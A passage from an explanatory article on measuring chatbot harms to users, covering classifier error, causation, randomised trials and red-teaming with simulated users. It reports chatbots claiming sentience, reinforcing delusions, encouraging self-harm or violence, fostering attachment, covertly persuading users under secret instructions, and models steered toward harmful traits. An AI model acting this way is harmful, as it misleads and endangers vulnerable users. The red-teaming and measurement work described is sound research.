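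The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence of what users want. People who rate conversations may differ from people who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which reply people would prefer. They assembled 360 artificial conversations designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked without the model. So this preference model did not favour disempowering replies the way users seem to, but training a chatbot to score well on it would not have reduced such replies much either.

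Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the study looked for a trend in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal subjects became more common, but rates also rose within those subjects. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but a new model alone would not explain why it continued over several months.

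Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Alternatively, only the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. As models made fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer people had a reason to complain, so disturbing conversations would make up a larger share of the remaining ratings.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed signs of distress or unusual attachment in a given week. The newsletter Platformer converted these percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users.

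| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

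OpenAI's figures mostly describe users' mental state, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. Some of these people were surely unwell before they used ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Other evidence is needed to determine whether it made anyone worse. A first step would be to find out how often ChatGPT answered such users badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it did not give the rate before or after. The updated model scored between 91% and 97% on OpenAI's automated tests. Those tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

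The weekly estimate alone also cannot establish what share of users show signs of suicidal planning over a year. In a stable group of users, the yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%) if they were different people every week. The true figure is presumably somewhere between the two.

Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports later figures from OpenAI: the average teenage user spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight. There can still be a small group of very heavy users when the average is low, and even 1% of teenage users would be a larger share than any in the table above. But a three-hour chat might be for homework, so this is not an estimate of dependence.

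### Logs from people who report harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* studies people who say that a chatbot harmed them. Its 19 participants supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, and a language model labelled the messages.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%.

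None of these percentages applies to users in general. All 19 participants showed signs of delusion because the researchers excluded logs without them. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a chatbot's claim to be sentient is a warning sign. Chatbots may make the same claim to many people who dismiss it.

In the logs, these users had about 250 conversations each on average, and the median conversation was only 14 messages long. A random sample of conversations would miss this pattern, and a classifier that processes one transcript at a time could easily overlook these users.

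### From conversations to people

A rate per conversation does not determine how many people are affected. Suppose that every user has 500 conversations, and that each conversation independently has a 0.076% chance of severe reality distortion potential. The probability that a user has at least one such conversation is

1 − (1 − 0.00076)^500 ≈ 0.32

so nearly a third of users would have one. Now suppose that the same total number of severe conversations all belong to 1% of users. Each of those users has 38 of them on average, and the other 99% of users have none. A random sample of conversations would give 0.076% in both cases.

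The real distribution is probably closer to the second case than the first. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion generally rose with the user's vulnerability, attachment and dependence, and a person who is isolated or in crisis in one conversation is likely to be so in the next. The study could not link conversations from the same person, so how concentrated the risk is remains unknown. The 76,000 severe conversations a day might involve nearly as many people, or a much smaller group who each have several a day.

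Sampling by conversation also gives heavy users more weight. Someone who starts ten chats a day is ten times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who starts one. If heavy users face a higher risk in each conversation, the measured rate will be higher than the average user's risk per conversation.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and says that studying whole users could help it to recognise sustained patterns.

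### When the classifier is wrong

Harmful conversations are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can produce a misleading count. Two quantities matter. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. If both are known, a standard formula corrects the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

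Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity flags 0.5% of conversations. The formula gives a true rate of harmful conversations of (0.005 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.998 − 1), or about 0.33%. Of 100,000 conversations, about 334 are harmful, and the classifier catches about 301 of them. It also flags about 199 harmless ones, so about two in five of its 500 flags are wrong. At 99.5% specificity, false alarms alone could account for all 500 flags.

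Small error rates distort the estimate more when the harm is rarer. For severe reality distortion, the measured rate was 0.076%. Assuming 90% sensitivity, the true rate would be 0.084% if specificity were perfect, but only 0.029% if specificity were 99.95%. To be reasonably sure that specificity is at least 99.95%, reviewers would have to check about 6,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms.

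The validation by Sharma and colleagues was much smaller. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in all. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable agreement for subjective ratings, but errors of one level can still distort the severe rates. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.076% rated severe.

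Other mistakes lower the count. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening step threw out 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Correcting for that alone would raise the rate from 0.076% to about 0.086%. The model also misclassified some conversations, marking users as treating Claude as a master when they were making Claude call *them* master.

The published margins of error account only for chance in which conversations the researchers sampled, not for other sources of error. The range for actualised reality distortion is narrow, 0.045% to 0.052%, because the sample was so large. The researchers themselves say that their results are not "high-precision estimates".

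A more practical check is to read the messages the classifier flagged. In the *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* study, two researchers read every message that the language model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones. Reading flagged messages removes false alarms but cannot find messages the model missed, such as one that refers to suicide by a euphemism.

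Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, applied a similar correction to a different problem, users' hostility towards chatbots. They studied 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. A list of hostile phrases and an automated moderation system together flagged 3.0% of users' messages. A language model then judged samples of the flagged messages. It found that about 39.5% of those caught only by the phrase list were genuinely hostile to the chatbot, against 8.1% of those caught only by the moderation system, most of which were requests for offensive material. Correcting for these errors reduced the rate to 0.90%.

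A small check for missed cases suggested instead that the methods undercount mistreatment. Among 29 messages that neither method had flagged, the researchers found four that met their broader definition of mistreatment. If those 29 were typical of unflagged messages, missed cases would far outnumber detected ones, but the sample is too small to establish this.

Errors also accumulate when flagged messages are used to count affected users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a user counts as affected after one flagged message. Among users who send 50 messages a week, about 0.05% would be flagged by mistake each week, equal to most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis or mania. OpenAI does not describe how it converts message counts into user counts. It says that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small differences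 in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

### Comparing one chatbot with another

Even an accurate rate can be a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves, because different chatbots attract different people. In the Chatbot Arena data, the share of conversations in which users sent harassing messages ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b. This gap does not necessarily mean that fastchat-t5-3b provoked its users about thirteen times as often.

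Zeng and colleagues tested this by separating each user's opening message, which the model could not have influenced, from the messages sent after a reply. Harassment in opening messages varied about 36-fold between models, while harassment after a reply varied less than sevenfold. Many opening messages were copies of the same text, but removing the duplicates still left a 15-fold difference. Most of the gap between models therefore reflected who used them and why. Models with little safety training attracted users whose first messages were hostile or explicit.

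In the same data, a pattern found within conversations reverses when models are compared. Users were more likely to turn hostile just after a chatbot had apologised, and this held for 20 of 23 models. But models that apologised more often received less hostility overall. Neither result establishes that apologies provoke people or calm them down, because apologies tend to come after mistakes, and models that apologise a lot also differ from the others in many ways.

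These were hostile users on a testing site, and people who become dependent on a chatbot may choose one for different reasons. But selection is at least as serious a problem for interaction harms. A companionship app could easily have ten times Claude's rate of severe attachment, either because the app fosters attachment or because lonely people seek it out. Sharma and colleagues expect such differences between providers and have published their instructions to the rating model so that other companies can run the same count. Using the same instructions would make the counts comparable, but the companies' users would still differ.

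Zeng and colleagues' split could help here too. If a user is already in crisis in the opening message, the replies in that conversation did not cause it, although earlier conversations might have. Signs that first appear later are better evidence that the replies contributed, but not proof, because some people don't mention an existing problem until many messages in. A fairer comparison would give different models the same conversations, as developers do when they replay past chats with a new model before release.

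## Showing that the chatbot caused the harm

Researchers can compare how badly several chatbots behave by giving them the same conversations, but this doesn't show whether the worst one hurts anyone. To show harm, they need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. Nobody can observe this, and people who don't use chatbots are a poor comparison group because people in distress may be more likely to seek chatbots out.

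Suppose a survey shows that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. This result could have any of three explanations, and the survey would look the same in each case. The chatbot may have made the heavy users lonelier, or loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more (reverse causation). Or a third factor, such as a divorce, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use, without either causing the other (confounding).

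Many people turn to chatbots for support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* found that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though some surveyed only people who already used chatbots. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most respondents ranked constant availability as their main reason for using them, and the reasons overall resembled known barriers to professional care, such as cost and stigma. Someone who can't afford a therapist may therefore use a chatbot more as they get worse.

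### Deaths that would have happened anyway

A distressing final conversation is not enough to show that a chatbot caused a user's death. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Then about 72,000 users a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to the chatbot about their despair shortly before they died.

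If the chatbot raised everyone's risk by 1%, there would be 720 more deaths a year, but nobody could tell from individual cases which deaths it had caused. Lowering the risk by 1% would save 720 people a year, who would be even harder to identify because investigators only examine deaths that occurred.

Both inputs are approximate. The 800 million is OpenAI's figure for weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. *The Parallel Consultation* gives a 2025 figure of 700 million, which would reduce the expected deaths to 63,000. The World Health Organization estimates the worldwide suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000, but the rate in the United States is about 14, which would raise the expected deaths to 112,000. ChatGPT's users are also not a random sample of the world's population. The argument works with any of these numbers, but 72,000 is not a count of ChatGPT users who died.

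Researchers could detect the extra deaths in whole-population statistics only if they knew precisely how many deaths to expect. An excess of 720 would stand out from chance variation, which is about 270 for a count of 72,000 (its square root). But the expected number depends on users' ages, countries and mental health, so researchers don't know it exactly, and a 1% error in it would be as large as the whole effect.

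### Case reports and health records

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is a clinical case report that describes one patient in detail. The patient's clinicians did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of the illness, but one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline. Clinicians who know a patient can establish the order of events and consider other explanations better than researchers can with a large dataset. But clinicians tend to write up striking cases, so journals are unlikely to include patients whom a chatbot helped in ordinary ways, such as by persuading them to get some sleep.

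Reviews of such reports can make the evidence look larger than it is. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a table of numbered cases includes two entries that are not patients, an expert commentary (Case 21) and a review of other literature (Case 22).

Health records let researchers count cases among a known number of patients. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot rarely set off new symptoms. It had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%.

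Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, much like earlier patients who believed that their radio was listening to them. Only 29% of these patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 61% of the chatbot users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Age may also explain the difference, since first episodes usually come early in adult life, and Kirk and colleagues found that younger people were more likely to use AI for company or support.

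Of the 28 cases linked to chatbot use, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point to that model's sycophancy, but more than half of the study period fell after the release. Chatbots were also becoming more popular, and clinicians more likely to ask about them. The study covers a single hospital system, and nobody has clinically validated the scale it used to rate cases.

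Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search of 53,974 patients' psychiatric records in Denmark. Only 126 patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot. For 38 of them, chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Eleven of the 38 cases involved delusions, about 0.02% of all patients, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

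Both studies probably undercount cases, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. Neither compares its patients with similar patients who did not use one. If a patient's psychosis got worse during a month of heavy chatbot use, the record cannot show whether it would have got worse anyway. The illness may also cause the heavy use, since mania can make people talk more, including to chatbots.

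### What surveys add

Surveys reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. Morrin and colleagues cite survey data suggesting that people who use chatbots more tend to have worse mental health. Respondents to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, however, mostly considered chatbots helpful, and few reported bad experiences. Both findings could be true even if chatbots had no effect on mental health, if unhappy people use them more and like having someone to talk to. The second paper cautions that finding a chatbot helpful does not mean that it improves a mental health condition. Surveys also miss people who became too ill to answer or who died.

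### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments at random, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause.

OpenAI and MIT ran one of the best-known trials of this kind. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

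People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. On this question, the trial amounts to a survey that followed people for four weeks, with the same problems of reverse causation and confounding.

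The randomised comparisons gave smaller and less consistent differences. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

Adjusting for time causes a problem, because the voices led people to use the chatbot longer, for about 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes may be keener on it than someone who talks to an engaging voice for six minutes, so the adjusted analysis no longer compares the groups as they were randomly assigned.

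On average, participants became slightly less lonely during the four weeks and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants also differed from people who become attached to a chatbot on their own. They received $100 for finishing, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying report, and most had never used a companion chatbot.

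*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to Replika for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with a control group who played word games. The trial found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, which could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to see people or left them wanting company.

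Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's personality can create attachment. They found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or sharing personal details. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold to very warm, by strengthening or weakening this pattern. They then randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants to one version, which the participant talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

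On scales from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood than people with the colder ones. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. As the warm chatbots' appeal faded, participants showed growing signs of attachment and a greater wish for AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychosocial health.

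The trial is good evidence that a design choice can cause attachment, because users were randomly assigned to different versions. It is also relevant to commercial products, since the median model released in 2025 was warmer, by the same measure, than the default version in the trial. But the trial did not show that the attached users were worse off.

A chatbot's memory may also affect how people use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from a chatbot every day for five days. Those whose chatbot drew on earlier conversations or on a questionnaire differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. The study was too short to tell whether such differences turn into dependence.

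Some trials have found benefits. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* describes a randomised trial in which Therabot, a therapy chatbot tested by Dartmouth researchers, significantly reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so part of the improvement may come from attention and expectation. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* also reports possible benefits for depression and anxiety from the purpose-built chatbots Woebot and Wysa, but describes the overall evidence as preliminary. These findings do not establish that a general assistant helps people in the same way, and a delusion reinforced by a general assistant is not evidence against Therabot.

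Experiments on sycophantic advice, such as Batista and Griffiths' with a number puzzle and Conlon and Schwardmann's with investment choices, can show whether the advice changes a judgement in a single sitting. Their outcomes are too narrow to show whether it leads people to end a friendship or stop taking medication.

### Do small influences add up?

Four weeks may be too short for harms that build up gradually. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a longer trial, though it measured political opinion, not mental health. The researchers built a chatbot platform, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted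 naturally. The other two groups kept an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point. The one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, because its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A more sensitive scale built from three questions did detect a small covert effect, 0.034 standard deviations against 0.36 for the open conversation. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

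One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to make the argument. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected people only through that argument, the average effect on those who received it because of the instructions was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

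The influence also did not appear to accumulate. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear upward trend. People whose usual conversations offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. The estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. This suggests that the influence faded between mentions, although people were not randomly assigned to these two groups.

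The trial is evidence against the idea that any slight slant will have a large effect if a chatbot repeats it for long enough. It is much weaker evidence about delusions and dependence, because participants heard about basic income in two or three conversations on average over eight weeks, and the sentences naming it typically came to 54 words per conversation. The chatbot also argued against what participants believed, whereas in a delusional spiral the user raises the subject, perhaps every day, and the chatbot agrees.

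The open conversation is closer to a spiral in intensity, because the two sides discussed one subject at length. In another part of the study, people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. Their opinions of social media rose by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of the shift remained three weeks later. A single focused conversation can therefore have a lasting effect, but the study did not test the effect of dozens of such conversations.

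### What an average near zero can hide

Suppose a chatbot slightly improves the mood of 99% of its users, by 0.02 standard deviations each, and badly harms the remaining 1%, by 2 standard deviations each. The average effect is

0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 2 = −0.0002

which no trial could distinguish from zero. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the chatbot does nothing, although one user in a hundred is much worse off.

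A trial could look for the harmed minority directly, by counting severe outcomes or by studying people at high risk. But even a large trial may include very few people who are harmed. If none of 2,000 participants suffers a severe harm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15% (using the standard approximation of 3 divided by the number of participants). Among 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people. Trial participants may also be safer than ordinary users because they may be monitored, as Kirk and colleagues' participants were throughout.

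A trial to test whether chatbots increase suicide would have to be impossibly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% increase over 9 deaths per 100,000, it would need to follow two groups of about 1.7 billion people each for a year. Detecting a doubling would still take about 260,000 people in each group. Trials therefore measure things that might lead to suicide, such as loneliness and dependence, and researchers need other kinds of evidence to estimate the effect on deaths.

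An ethics committee should refuse a trial that offers suicidal people a chatbot that might make them worse. Researchers can instead compare large numbers of people who did and did not use a chatbot, adjusting for their earlier health in the hope that this removes most of the confounding.

### The probability of causation

Suppose such a study produced a trustworthy relative risk (RR), which is the risk of an outcome among people who used a chatbot divided by the risk among comparable people who did not. The RR can be converted into a probability that the chatbot caused the outcome in a particular user.

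Imagine that 150 out of a large group of users develop a delusion, and that 100 of them would have done so without the chatbot. The relative risk is 1.5, and the chatbot accounts for 50 of the 150 cases. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the probability that it caused any one of them is one third. In general,

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 2, half of the cases would not have happened without the chatbot. A relative risk therefore has to exceed 2 to meet the usual standard of proof in civil lawsuits, "more likely than not". At a relative risk of 3, the share of cases due to the chatbot is two thirds. For the 1% increase in suicides, it is just under 1%, because the chatbot would have caused 720 of the 72,720 deaths.

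The formula assumes that the relative risk reflects causation and not confounding. If distressed people seek out chatbots, a study could find a relative risk of 2 even when the true figure is 1, and the formula would then give 50% when the right answer is zero.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot never prevents the outcome. If the chatbot causes 100 suicides and prevents 100 others, the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, although 100 people died because of the chatbot. Similarly, if the chatbot led someone to die in March who would otherwise have died in October, that year's death count would not change. In both cases the formula gives too low an answer, so a relative risk below 2 does not prove that the chatbot probably played no part.

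Finally, the average relative risk may not match any user's actual relative risk. If everyone starts with the same risk of developing a delusion, and the chatbot multiplies that risk by 6 for a tenth of users and has no effect on the rest, the average relative risk is 1.5. If 150 users then develop a delusion, about 90 of them belong to the unaffected majority, and the chatbot caused none of their cases. The other 60 belong to the susceptible tenth, and the chatbot caused about 50 of theirs. The probability of causation is therefore zero for the first group and five sixths for the second, although the average across all the cases is one third.

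Nobody has yet measured a reliable relative risk of psychosis or suicide for chatbot users. The health-record studies can't provide one because they don't compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots. Until someone measures one, the formula is useful mainly for showing how strong the evidence would have to be.

### What a transcript adds

A transcript can help show which group a person belongs to. Suppose the probability of causation is one third before anyone reads the conversation, or odds of 1 to 2. The transcript shows that the chatbot introduced the idea of a conspiracy and that the user doubted it at first. If such a transcript is four times as likely when the chatbot caused the delusion as when it did not, the odds become 4 to 2 and the probability rises to two thirds. The factor of four is invented, and experts would argue about it in a real case.

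Timing is probably the most useful thing a transcript records. It may show that a user had decided against a suicide plan but returned to it after the chatbot supplied a missing detail, or that the user was about to call a friend until the chatbot discouraged it. A chatbot that repeatedly urged the user to seek help is unlikely to have caused the suicide, even if the user's last conversation was with it. Whether the law treats the suicide as the user's own independent act is a separate question from whether the chatbot contributed to it.

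A harm can have several causes, each of them necessary. A patient might have become manic only because of a drug, and refused treatment only because a chatbot told them that they were well. If either the drug or the chatbot had been absent, they might have avoided hospital. Showing that the drug contributed therefore does not rule out the chatbot. The probabilities of causation for the two can add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of the blame.

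Hindsight makes transcripts hard to judge fairly. A reader who knows that the user died will notice warning signs that also appear in the chats of many people who are still alive. One remedy is to mix the transcript with those of similar users who came to no harm, and ask readers to judge them without knowing who died. Records from before the conversation also matter, because the transcript may not show what the user already believed. In Nora's case, old messages to her sister could show whether she suspected her colleagues before she told the chatbot about the meeting.

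## Red-teaming with long conversations and simulated users

Reading a transcript after someone has died may help establish what went wrong, but too late to help that person. Before users encounter a system, developers try to find its failures by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. A red-teamer usually plays someone with bad intentions, asks for something the chatbot should refuse, and succeeds if the chatbot gives one bad reply. Such a test would never include someone like Nora, who came to see a plot in fourteen small incidents at work. She is sincere and asks for nothing forbidden, and a reviewer would approve every reply she gets.

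### What a hostile tester misses

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, deliberately made three small open models worse and compared their results on different tests. They chose eight harmful traits, including validating feelings without offering guidance, reinforcing paranoia and romanticising loss. For each trait, they had a model answer the same questions with and without the trait, and took the average difference in its internal activity, a list of numbers v. They then added v to the model's activity h as it wrote new replies:

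h_steered = h_original + αv

where α sets the strength. Adding several traits at once tends to produce gibberish, so they kept only the part of each v that lay within the model's normal range of activity.

On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 hostile requests, the steered models gave unsafe answers at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the original Llama-3.1-8B. But the steered models did worse than the originals when replying to people in distress. A language model graded these replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). On single messages, the original Llama scored 4.3 and the more harmful of its two steered versions scored 3.1. In 20-turn conversations, they scored 4.1 and 2.3. The steered models got worse after the second turn, while the originals stayed good throughout.

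Steering mostly made the models too accommodating, which a test of refusals cannot detect. In one version of Qwen3-14B, the score for romanticising loss and attachment rose from 8% to 86%, while the score for dismissing someone in crisis rose only from 0% to 4%.

The long conversations were artificial, however. For each one, the researchers cut a single long message into sentences and sent them one at a time, so the user never reacted to the chatbot. Some steered models also became less coherent, which may explain part of their low scores. No human checked the grades. Chia and colleagues used the steered Llama to develop a protective instruction, but the instruction raised the average score only from 2.43 to 2.88. A deliberately harmful model may be more useful for checking tests, because if it scores well on a test, that test is not measuring harm.

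### From a persona to a score

Medical schools test how trainee doctors handle a long conversation. Morrin and colleagues point out that the trainees talk to actors who play patients, and that examiners judge the whole interview. In red-teaming, a simulated user can take the actor's place. This is a language model instructed to play a person with a given history and state of mind.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how chatbots treat 13- to 17-year-olds. Twelve clinicians first created the personas by writing 106 scenarios, some based on real cases and some invented. Each scenario gave the teenager's age, history, available support and reason for opening the chat, plus an opening message and facts to reveal later. A second clinician checked that each one sounded realistic.

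GPT-5.6 Terra then played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. It wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last reply, so the same scenario could develop differently with each chatbot. When a chatbot suggested outside help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, who might agree to tell a parent in one copy and decline in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's reply.

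The researchers and clinicians developed a scoring rubric of 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review. A language model marked each applicable criterion as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. The rubric distinguishes harmful help from a missed warning sign, which a single overall grade would not do.

The last step is to check the automated grades against clinicians' judgements. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test for high-risk mental health conversations, clinicians rate each transcript independently and then agree on a rating. The developers use these agreed ratings to calibrate the automated grader.

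Across 32,555 conversations, the chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. The rate fell to 24.9% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, and failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. Even with these instructions, the chatbots responded inadequately to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and for self-harm the figure stayed close to 75%.

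In the copied conversations without the extra instructions, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points after the teenager pushed back against a limit. This comparison leaves out chatbots that never set a limit, which may be the least safe.

### Testing for dependence, flattery and lost judgement

Two broader tests cover subtler behaviour, such as flattery and taking over people's decisions. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) invited researchers, experts and organisations to submit criteria for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* and adapted others from existing tests. Claude Opus 5 drafted specific criteria from this material, and in-house experts revised them. The benchmark has 809 criteria from 26 sources, 460 for behaviour a chatbot should show and 349 for behaviour it should avoid.

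GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three scenarios for each criterion, each with a teenage and an adult version, making 4,854 versions in all. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in conversations of up to six turns with each of ten models, and GPT-5.6 Luna graded all 48,540 conversations.

| Model | Showed the desirable behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% |
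| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |
| All ten | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. On criteria about emotional dependence, they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 35% of conversations.

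In one failure, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a secure but stagnant job and an offer in another city. Terra first asked questions and suggested a way to compare the two. The user grew impatient and demanded an answer, and Terra told them to turn down the offer. When the user challenged this, Terra admitted it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs.

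These percentages do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The simulated user sounded sincere but had secret instructions to bring about the failure and to change tactics if the chatbot resisted. Experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. In a small experiment, removing the secret aim lowered the rate of detected failures only from 39.8% to 35.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scenarios themselves may put enough pressure on the chatbot to cause failures.

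*EUDAIMONIA*, first released in May 2026, uses messages based on those of real users. Its researchers wrote a code of conduct for chatbots after two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists. They also consulted safety staff at several AI companies and lawyers involved in court cases over young users' deaths. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, should not manufacture intimacy, and should not prolong conversations for the sake of it.

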